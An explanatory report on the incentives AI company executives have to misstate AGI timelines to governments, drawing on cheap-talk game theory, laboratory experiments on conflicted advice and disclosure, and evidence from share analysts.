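# AI developers' incentives to overstate or understate AGI timelines to governments

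## What developers tell governments about AGI timelines, and what misstating them would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. Companies trying to build one or both include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Nvidia, which sells much of the industry's computing hardware, profit indirectly from this work.

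A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over dates, such as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2029. Executives seldom give politicians probabilities and instead name a year or a range of years. They have a stake in how the audience reacts, because their companies' valuations, regulation and public support all depend partly on how close AGI seems. An executive overstates by telling an audience that AGI is nearer, or more certain to be near, than the executive believes. Understating means making AGI seem further away or less certain to be near than the executive believes, including by withholding a date they have in mind.

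### The forecasts and their definitions

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has given the plainest recent forecast. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) reports that he became Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026, and that he by then considered AGI "close at hand". Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by October he expected it in two to three years, so around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had reportedly said three to five. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test is demanding enough that a system could take over most office work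 and still fail it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It needs no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment or robots. Its developer could run millions of copies, separately or in teams, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote that such a system might be one to two years away, or considerably further off. By June he had made the forecast conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power, hold for "only a year or two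 longer".

OpenAI's forecasts are harder to pin down. Futurism quotes the company's usual definition of AGI, a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune (2025) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told a German newspaper in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models able to do things that people cannot do. A model could meet that description and still fall well short of OpenAI's definition of AGI.

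In 2026 OpenAI's leaders began to describe AGI as already here or nearly so. Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close, then said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one, according to a blog digest, *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. According to the same digest, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that he did not think anyone was anywhere close. In September OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. It was once also a legal term in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that made the arrival of AGI a trigger, so money depended on how AGI was defined.

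Meta's best-known statement on AGI timelines is more about method than date. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, would not produce human-level AI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts his view with the forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These statements differ in the kind of claim they make as well as in date. Hassabis gives a range of dates, Amodei a conditional forecast, and Altman (in 2025) a latest date. Executives can also define AGI differently, so whether their dates match doesn't show whether they agree about the technology. A speaker who shifts from one definition to another can give an earlier date without changing what they expect the machines to do.

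### Where officials hear them

Sworn testimony to a legislature leaves the strongest record, because it is transcribed and lying under oath is a crime. Lying about a forecast would be hard to prosecute, though, since a prosecutor would have to show that the witness privately believed something else. Written answers to government consultations are usually made public too. They are also useful for studying motives, because they set the forecast beside the developer's requests, as Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House did.

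Public essays also last, but investors, recruits and rivals read them as well as officials. Altman wrote for all of these readers in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he said that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence". Amodei aimed his June essay more directly at policymakers. Anthropic released it with a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models and a policy framework for job losses, and promised substantial funding to support both.

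Summits leave a partial record of what developers tell governments. At a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, Altman took questions on stage from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Reporters could quote what he said there, but nobody publishes transcripts of the conversations around such an event.

Private briefings leave the least record. In *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage*, Curi and Fried (2026) cite OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, on "dozens of meetings" with officials. They also describe plans for President Trump and the Speaker of the House to meet executives on 29 September, with Brockman, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among those coming to Washington. In the same month, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI had backed out of testifying at a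 hearing. Lehane replied that the company had engaged constructively, and one senior Democratic aide called it highly accessible and straightforward in disagreement. Both accounts can be true, because a company can talk to officials constantly and say very little under oath. That doesn't show that executives forecast one thing in private and another in public, but such a difference would be hardest to detect in private meetings.

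### Why the date matters to an official

Amodei's June essay argues that Congress can need several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right about the date, legislators who start drafting a law when the technology arrives will be too late. But a law drafted now may regulate machines that nobody ends up building if AGI is twenty years off.

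The expected date of AGI affects spending first. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a minister who expects AGI in 2028 has to approve them now for them to be ready in time. Barfield observes that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it.

The case for export controls on advanced chips also depends on the AGI timeline. The controls delay the targeted country, which can eventually learn to make its own chips. A delay of a few years could decide a race that ends in 2029 but would matter much less in one that ends in 2045. In labour policy, a short timeline is a reason to collect data on job losses and rework the tax system before the losses come, while a long one leaves room to wait.

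A short timeline doesn't commit a developer to asking for any particular policy on safety rules, though it raises the stakes of whichever policy the developer asks for. Amodei recounts that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought binding rules were premature because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that it later supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wants to require the most advanced models to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and to let the government block a release. Hassabis expects AGI on a broadly similar schedule but argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better. Kanchwala quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

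### Sincerity, accuracy and four explanations

An official who hears such a forecast needs to find out whether the speaker believes it and whether it is accurate. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. An executive can lie about a date and turn out to be right by luck, or give an honest estimate that is wrong by decades.

A little notation keeps them apart. Take the claim that AGI will arrive within two years. Let *s* be the probability the speaker states, *p* the probability the speaker believes, and *q* the probability that a competent person with no stake would reach after seeing everything the speaker has seen. Then

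*s* − *q* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)

The first bracket measures insincerity, and is positive when the speaker overstates and negative when the speaker understates. The second measures how far the speaker's belief departs from a sound reading of the evidence. Even *q* is only a probability, and events with a well-judged 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten, so one missed date doesn't show whether the speaker was insincere or misread the evidence.

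Four explanations compete to account for a forecast of early AGI.

1. *Deliberate misstatement.* The speaker doesn't believe the forecast and makes it for gain. Critics often imply this, usually by pointing at the gain. Futurism, for instance, notes that Altman's confidence about knowing how to build AGI "dovetails perfectly" with OpenAI's need for more money and computing power. The fit is real, but a sincere believer would need the money just as badly.
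2. *Motivated belief.* The speaker is sincere, but an interest in the forecast's being true has bent the belief. Someone whose fortune is in company shares may find the encouraging results easier to credit than the discouraging ones, and never notice.
3. *Selection effect.* People who already expect AGI soon tend to found, join and lead the companies building it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, offered this to Barfield as a possible reason why industry leaders and academics disagree so sharply. No one's belief has to bend after they take the job.
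4. *A sound reading of private evidence.* The speaker has seen results that outsiders haven't, and has judged them well.

Selection can also skew opinion among academics. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But if optimists leave for the companies, those who stay in universities will lean sceptical, so their majority view is not a neutral benchmark. The survey also covered the prospects of current approaches rather than when AGI might arrive, and it predates the models of 2026.

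In Chapel Hill, Altman openly appealed to private evidence when he told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" that OpenAI had much more capable models coming soon. Outsiders could check part of that claim the next day, when OpenAI released Astra. But Curi and Fried report that by the end of the month the company had scrapped an updated version of Astra over safety concerns, so another part of the claim may never be checked. Amodei's June essay relies less on trust, because its main support is the decade-long record of the scaling laws, which outsiders can examine and dispute.

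Suppose an executive tells an energy minister, "We put the chance of AGI within two years at 60%, so our grid connection can't wait." Each of the four explanations can account for this statement. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | States (*s*) | Believes (*p*) | Disinterested reading of the same evidence (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misstatement | 60% | 15% | 15% |
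| Motivated belief | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Selection effect | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Sound reading of private evidence | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The minister hears only the number in the first column. Private notes or messages would expose deliberate misstatement, since only in that case do the stated and believed figures differ. They would not distinguish motivated belief from selection, because in both cases the executive believes the stated figure. The executive's earlier estimates would distinguish them, since someone whose shares had influenced their belief would have given a lower figure before owning any, while someone selected for their belief would have said 60% all along. Someone without a stake would have to see the private evidence to identify a sound reading of it. Real cases will also combine these explanations. A founder who entered the industry because they already believed AGI was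 near can acquire a motive to believe it once there, and can also round up when speaking to a minister.

Unlike the executive in the example, many forecasters say "could" instead of giving a figure, which makes even insincerity hard to define. Amodei's earlier remark that the milestone "could come as early as 2026", which Barfield quotes, is compatible with thinking the probability is 5% or 50%. If a speaker means 5% and a listener assumes 50%, the listener has a false impression even though the speaker has said nothing untrue.

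### Near is not the same as dangerous

Claims about when AGI will come often accompany claims about how dangerous it will be, and critics often answer the two as if they were one claim. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". He then caricatured their pitch as saying that the technology is so dangerous that only they can operate it, and so everyone else depends on them. This is an argument about why the companies warn of danger. It doesn't address when AGI will come or whether it will be dangerous, since a self-serving warning can be correct. Kersting argues separately that human intelligence is so diverse and so good that computers will take a long time to match it, if they ever do. That argument is about the date, and it needs an answer on its merits whatever anyone's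 motives are.

In their public statements, developers separate how soon AGI will arrive from how dangerous it will be. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in July 2026 that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, had already arrived and did not mean the end of the world. Amodei warns of grave risks, but he acknowledges in his January essay that some or all of them may not materialise even if AI advances quickly.

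Developers also have different motives for misstating how near AGI is and how dangerous it is. Saying that AGI is near makes a company look valuable to investors, while telling a regulator that it is dangerous invites rules that cost the company money. Those rules can still benefit an established firm if they form a regulatory moat, which means that the firm can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. An executive might therefore exaggerate the nearness and play down the danger, or do the opposite, so evidence of bad faith about one is weak evidence of bad faith about the other.

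## What theory and experiments show about advice from an interested party

An official who knows that a developer gains from a short AGI timeline has reason to doubt the developer's forecast but not to ignore it, because the developer may still know more about the technology than anyone else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of how much a listener can learn in this position. It deals with "cheap talk", meaning statements that the speaker can make at no expense and the listener can't check. Most AGI forecasts fit that description at the time an executive makes them.

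### The cheap-talk model

Let the truth be a number *t* from 0 to 1, where 0 means AGI is far off and 1 means it is imminent. The developer knows *t*, but the official knows only that all values are equally likely, so the official's initial best guess is 0.5. After hearing from the developer, the official settles on an estimate and acts on it.

The official wants the estimate to equal the truth, *t*. The developer wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias, and both know *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the value they want. If *b* is 0.1 and the truth is 0.3, the developer wants the official to act as though it were 0.4. This conflict of interest is mild because the developer wants the official to be only slightly wrong.

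Even so, the developer can't credibly report an exact number. If the official believed every report, a developer who knew the truth was 0.3 would report 0.4. An official who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.5, the official would subtract 0.2, and so on without end.

A cruder vocabulary can survive. Suppose the developer says "far" when the truth is below some cut *x* and "near" when it is above. An official who hears "far" knows that the truth lies between 0 and *x*, and so acts on the midpoint, *x*/2. After "near" the official acts on (1 + *x*)/2. For this arrangement to be stable, a developer exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two words, or developers close to it would switch. The estimate that this developer wants, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the official's two estimates:

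*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the official acts on an estimate of 0.15 after hearing "far" and 0.65 after hearing "near". A developer who knows the truth is 0.3 wants the official to act on 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so the developer is indifferent between the two reports. If the truth is 0.28, the developer wants 0.38, which is closer to 0.15, and says "far"; if it is 0.32, the developer wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.65, and says "near".

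A third word is not possible, because the same indifference condition at every cut makes each interval 4*b* (here 0.4) longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have lengths of ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small ℓ is. A larger bias moves the cut towards 0, which it reaches at *b* = 0.25. At that bias or above, the developer says "near" whatever the truth is, so the official learns nothing and stays at 0.5.

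Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium of such a game reveals only the interval that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands. An uninformative equilibrium always exists, because if the official ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful, and so the official is right to ignore it.

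When a speaker profits from short timelines, "far" is more informative than "near". A developer with *b* = 0.1 says "near" in 70% of cases, which raises the official's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65. It says "far" in the other 30%, which lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.15. If the developer wanted the official's estimate to be 0.1 too low, the cut would be at 0.7 and "near" would be the more informative word. An official therefore has to know whether the developer gains from short or long timelines before deciding which statements deserve attention.

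This official's estimates are right on average despite the developer's bias. The estimates of 0.15 and 0.65, weighted by how often they occur, average 0.5, which is also the average true value. The official does lose detail because of the bias. Still, hearing one of two words cuts the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, a fall of 63%, and an official who dismissed the developer as self-interested would lose that improvement. The developer also loses from the conflict of interest. Its average squared loss is 0.041, and would be only 0.01 if it could bind itself to report the exact truth.

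In this model, the conflict of interest causes vague language. Jeremy Stein applied the idea to the US central bank. In his version, the bank's announcements about future policy can be credible but never completely precise. A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by some year is vague in a similar way, though honest uncertainty would produce the same wording.

### More listeners, more advisers and checkable evidence

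Executives who forecast AGI in public are talking to investors as well as officials. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how a second listener changes what the first can believe. The model has two possible states of the world, which here can be "AGI is near" and "AGI is far". In private, a speaker can be credible to a listener only if, in both states, the speaker does at least as well when the listener believes the truth as when the listener believes the opposite. In public, both listeners hear the same words, so a gain from one listener believing the truth can offset a loss from the other believing it, and only the total has to be at least zero in each state.

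Take a developer whose investors reward nearness and whose regulator responds to it with costly rules. The following numbers are invented.

| | Gain from investors believing the truth | Gain from the regulator believing the truth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| AGI is far | −2 | +3 | +1 |

If this developer spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell investors that AGI is near and regulators that it is far, so neither could believe it. When it makes one public statement to both, it does best by telling the truth whether AGI is near or far, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its trade union to think it isn't.

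A second audience can also make advice less informative. A developer might have no reason to mislead an emergency planner in a private meeting. But if investors are also listening and matter more to the developer, it will say AGI is near whatever it believes, and the planner will learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the candidate will read it. They also show that a speaker may prefer to reveal nothing even when honest public talk is possible. For example, a boss with two candidates for one promotion may keep both of them by telling neither who will get it.

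Public forecasts aren't automatically more trustworthy than private ones. Mutual discipline works only if the audiences give the company opposing incentives. If officials respond to a short timeline with grid connections and subsidies, the company has reason to give them the same short timeline it gives investors, and speaking to both at once doesn't restrain it. Where the incentives do differ, a company that holds dozens of private meetings with officials can escape the discipline by telling each audience something different.

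An official can also consult someone with the opposite interest. In the worked example, this could be a sceptic who knows the truth as well as the developer does but wants the official's estimate to be 0.1 too low. In one stable arrangement, the developer says "far" only when the truth is below 0.2, and the sceptic says "near" only when it is above 0.8. The official acts on 0.1 when both say "far", on 0.9 when both say "near", and on 0.5 when the developer says "near" and the sceptic says "far". The average squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.019. The two disagree most of the time, and the official then learns only that the truth is between 0.2 and 0.8, but when they agree, the official can place it within a range only 0.2 wide.

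Laboratory evidence on opposed advisers is mixed. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017), pairs of biased advisers improved the decisions of an experimental "legislature", though less so when their biases were more extreme. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) also used two advisers, but each one's bias was private information. These advisers consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. An official who sets a developer against a sceptic therefore needs a fair idea of what each one wants. The sceptic also needs to know the relevant facts, because an academic who hasn't seen a company's unreleased models can dispute its reasoning but can't correct its account of them.

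Advice works differently when the developer holds evidence that the official can check. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose a developer has test results showing that *t* is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely, and always wants the official's estimate to be as high as possible. If every developer kept quiet, the official would assume 0.5, so a developer with 0.75 or 1 would do better to publish. The official would then take silence to mean 0, 0.25 or 0.5, which average 0.25, so a developer with 0.5 would publish too. That leaves 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so a developer with 0.25 would also publish, and the official would conclude that any developer who stays silent has 0.

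An official can apply this reasoning to a developer who says that AGI is near because of results nobody else has seen. If the results would be easy to show, withholding them suggests that they are weaker than claimed. But this inference holds only if the official is sure that the evidence exists and that the developer has no other reason to withhold it. AI companies often have other reasons, since a demonstration can reveal trade secrets to rivals and a model may be too dangerous to release. The inference is much stronger when a company refuses to give a government laboratory a confidential demonstration than when it declines to publish.

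### How far listeners trust biased advice

Cai and Wang tested the cheap-talk model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, journal version 2006). In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to a sender, who sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number, while senders earned most if the receiver overshot it by a fixed amount that both players knew. No two students were paired more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner.

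The correlations below show how closely the messages followed the truth and how closely the receivers followed the messages. The theoretical figures are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Gap between what sender and receiver want | Truth and message, in theory | Truth and message, observed | Message and action, in theory | Message and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
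| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The results supported Crawford and Sobel's main idea that less information gets through as interests diverge. But except when the gap in interests was smallest, senders told more of the truth than the theory predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern among Taiwanese participants in a similar five-number game, although behaviour came closer to theory in a simpler version with three numbers.

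With a gap of 4, receivers did not benefit from the senders' partial honesty. They earned an average of 65.8 points a round, when they could have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always picking 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the 29.5 that theory predicted. The messages did contain information, but receivers read them too literally. When the message was "5", for example, the secret number averaged 3.25. Partly honest advice may likewise not help officials who assume it is more honest than it is.

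Unlike Cai and Wang's receivers, people often don't know exactly what their advisers stand to gain. The usual remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make things worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in full. The experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for more accurate estimates.

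Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the latter cases, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this to the estimator. All advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so comparing it with their suggestion shows how far their advice departed from their own beliefs. The average jar held $18.16.

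| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their own estimates to $7.10. Estimators' answers were about $2.50 further from the suggestions, which was too little to offset the $4.00 rise in the suggestions. Their errors grew and they tended to earn less.

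People underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so in the coin-jar experiment inflated advice sometimes moved estimators closer to the right answer, and discounting it moved them further away. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, and errors were larger because individual estimates varied so widely. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same estimator throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 on average when estimators didn't know about the conflict and $255,000 when they did, although both groups of advisers privately estimated a little over $203,000. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, but not enough, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house.

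Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The other is moral, since an adviser who has warned the listener feels freer to mislead. Neither reason depends on the advice being about coins or houses, as it was in the experiments. An AI executive who first discloses an obvious financial interest may feel entitled to make a bolder forecast, and the official who hears the disclosure may feel safer relying on it.

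Other researchers have found disclosure less harmful. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the damage, but argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to the coin-jar task and concluded that mandatory disclosure can backfire but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition seems unlikely to make disclosure unnecessary for AGI forecasts. Officials don't hire one developer as a forecaster and dismiss another, and if all the developers gain from the same exaggeration, none of them gains by correcting it.

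### People who persuade themselves first

Besides lying, advisers in the coin-jar experiment may have deceived themselves. In their private estimates, which paid only for accuracy, advisers who gained from high estimates valued the jars about $1.20 higher than the others did, though that difference could be due to chance. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) directly tested the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves because sincere believers are more convincing.

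In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an "employer", face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that made an honest answer the best one. Since exactly half of the participants were in the top two, accurate answers would have averaged 50%. The average was 57.8% among people with nobody to persuade and 62.0% among those expecting to persuade an employer.

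The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic participant. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) independently found the same effect and one way it arises. When their participants could look for information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others searched in ways that made good news more likely.

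Self-persuasion also helped contestants persuade employers. Schwardmann and van der Weele showed each contestant a coloured ball that hinted at their result but was misleading a quarter of the time. The hint raised or lowered confidence partly at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of confidence from that of ability or charm. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's assessment by about a third of a point, and only part of this effect came from what the contestants said. Employers who had taken a short lesson in spotting lies showed no such effect.

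The prospect of an audience changed what the participants thought, so this is motivated belief rather than deliberate misstatement. The measured shifts were only four to six points, but they arose within minutes, over €15 and a test the participants had just taken. AI executives make the same case for years, for far larger sums, on a question where the evidence leaves more room for interpretation. A larger effect is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured one.

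### Share analysts and the investors who read them

Share analysts are a good real-world comparison because they publish opinions about an uncertain future while their employers profit from optimism. An analyst's bank may earn fees from the company the analyst rates. By the end of the 1990s, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 50 to 1, according to figures Cain cites. Eleven of the sixteen analysts following the energy company Enron still rated it "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

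In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see which investors allow for analysts' incentives. They assumed that large trades came from institutions such as pension funds and small ones from individuals. Large traders did nothing unusual after a "buy" recommendation and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the words literally, buying on "buy" and doing nothing on "hold". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more heavily when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares (managed their sale to investors). Small traders did not, and they lost money as a result.

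The large traders behaved much as the official should in the cheap-talk model. Analysts had an interest in saying "buy", so these traders learned almost nothing from that recommendation. They treated "hold" as bad news because it went against the analysts' interest.

*Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) found a similar split in 50 cases, taken from a legal settlement, where analysts' public statements had differed from their private beliefs. While the analysts were making the misleading statements, small trades were mostly purchases and large trades were mostly sales.

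Those 50 cases were deliberate, but most analysts who give optimistic advice might sincerely believe it. In a later paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated sincere optimism from strategy by comparing the same analysts' recommendations with their forecasts of company earnings. A sincere optimist should be too optimistic in both. Analysts whose banks had ties to the company gave more optimistic recommendations than other analysts but more pessimistic earnings forecasts, which looks like strategy rather than conviction. For the same reason, it is worth comparing what AI companies tell officials with what they tell securities regulators.

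### What does not carry over to AGI

The biggest difference between professional investors and officials hearing AGI forecasts is feedback. Professional investors see thousands of recommendations and learn within months how the shares performed. AGI will arrive at most once, and a minister who hears in 2026 that it will come in 2029 may have left office by then. Because the companies' definitions of AGI shift, people could also disagree about whether it has arrived. Cain suggests that disclosure should help experienced repeat players, including managers in government agencies. That describes an official who buys office equipment every year, but an official hearing AGI forecasts has no such experience to draw on and is closer to a small investor than to a pension fund.

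A little feedback probably wouldn't be enough anyway. Cai and Wang showed both players the secret number after every round and saw no clear learning in up to 31 rounds. In the coin-jar experiment, estimators learned the true values in the last three rounds but did no better. Officials can get some practice from forecasts about nearer events, such as a benchmark score or a product release, but a developer's record on those is only indirect evidence about AGI.

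The cheap-talk model also assumes that the official knows the developer's bias. If *b* = 0.1, hearing "near" should raise the official's estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, but if *b* = 0.25, it should leave the estimate at 0.5. An official who thinks the developer wants AGI to seem near, when it actually wants AGI to seem far off, will put the most trust in its least trustworthy statements, those saying that AGI is far off. Share analysts nearly always have an interest in optimism, whereas an AI developer may want AGI to seem near when it wants a power station and far off when it faces a new law.

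The participants in these experiments advised on things that already existed, such as coins in a jar or houses that had sold, whereas no executive can look up the date of AGI. Cai and Wang tried giving senders only a noisy signal of the secret number, and it made no noticeable difference. But the uncertainty in their game had a known size, and nobody knows how wrong an honest forecast of AGI is likely to be. Executives therefore have more room to persuade themselves and are less likely to be caught in a plain lie.

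The participants in these experiments were mostly anonymous students playing for a few dollars. The cheap-talk models leave out that an executive has to face the same officials again, which is a reason to be careful. But an executive also has a reason to exaggerate, because billions of dollars are at stake, far more than a laboratory can offer. The experiments can't show which incentive is stronger, so the $7 and four-point distortions they measured aren't estimates of how far off any AI company's forecast is.

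## Reasons to say AGI is near: evidence from what companies asked for

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had one known reason to exaggerate, but an AI developer can have several at once. Some are visible in its written submissions and testimony, which contain both forecasts and requests. A developer that says AGI is near may be trying to raise money, win public help with electricity and chips, enlist officials in a race against China, or obtain rules that hold back smaller rivals. To show that such a motive shaped the forecast, one would have to find something the developer did that the motive would explain and that a sincere forecaster wouldn't have done.

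### Raising money

Investors value a company by the profits they expect, and distant profits count for less than near ones. Suppose AGI would earn its developer a single profit of $1 trillion, and investors discount future money by 15% a year. That profit is worth about $658 billion today if they expect AGI in three years, and about $123 billion if they expect it in fifteen. The figures are invented, but they show how an earlier expected date can multiply a company's valuation without any change in its technology. The incentive to say AGI is near is therefore stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside investors, than for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their AI work from older businesses.

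In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement to a Senate committee on 8 May 2025, Altman (2025) both forecast AGI and appealed for money. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident that we'll reach that milestone", meaning AGI, "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. He called AGI a "weakly defined term" and took it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That is a lower bar than OpenAI's usual definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Later, Altman offered to help other countries build data centres if they invested in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project. OpenAI had announced this offer the day before (Fortune, 2025).

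Altman also argued that more investment would bring more progress. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If the logarithm is base 10, raising intelligence from 3 to 4 means going from 1,000 units of resources to 10,000, and reaching 5 takes 100,000. Each step takes ten times the resources of the one before, so spending can keep paying off only if the value of each step grows about as fast. Altman wrote that OpenAI believes the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The scaling laws, which he called incredibly precise, don't establish this, so investors have to take the economic half of the argument largely on trust.

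Testifying for Anthropic to senators in December, Chhabra (2025) introduced it as the fourth most valuable private company in the world and said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

If the need for money drives forecasts, companies that rely on outside investors should give earlier dates than companies that don't. The record loosely fits this. In early 2026 Hassabis, whose laboratory Alphabet funds, gave later dates than Amodei. But the two were forecasting different things. By October Hassabis had also moved his forecast earlier, and a search for outside investors is a poor explanation for that change.

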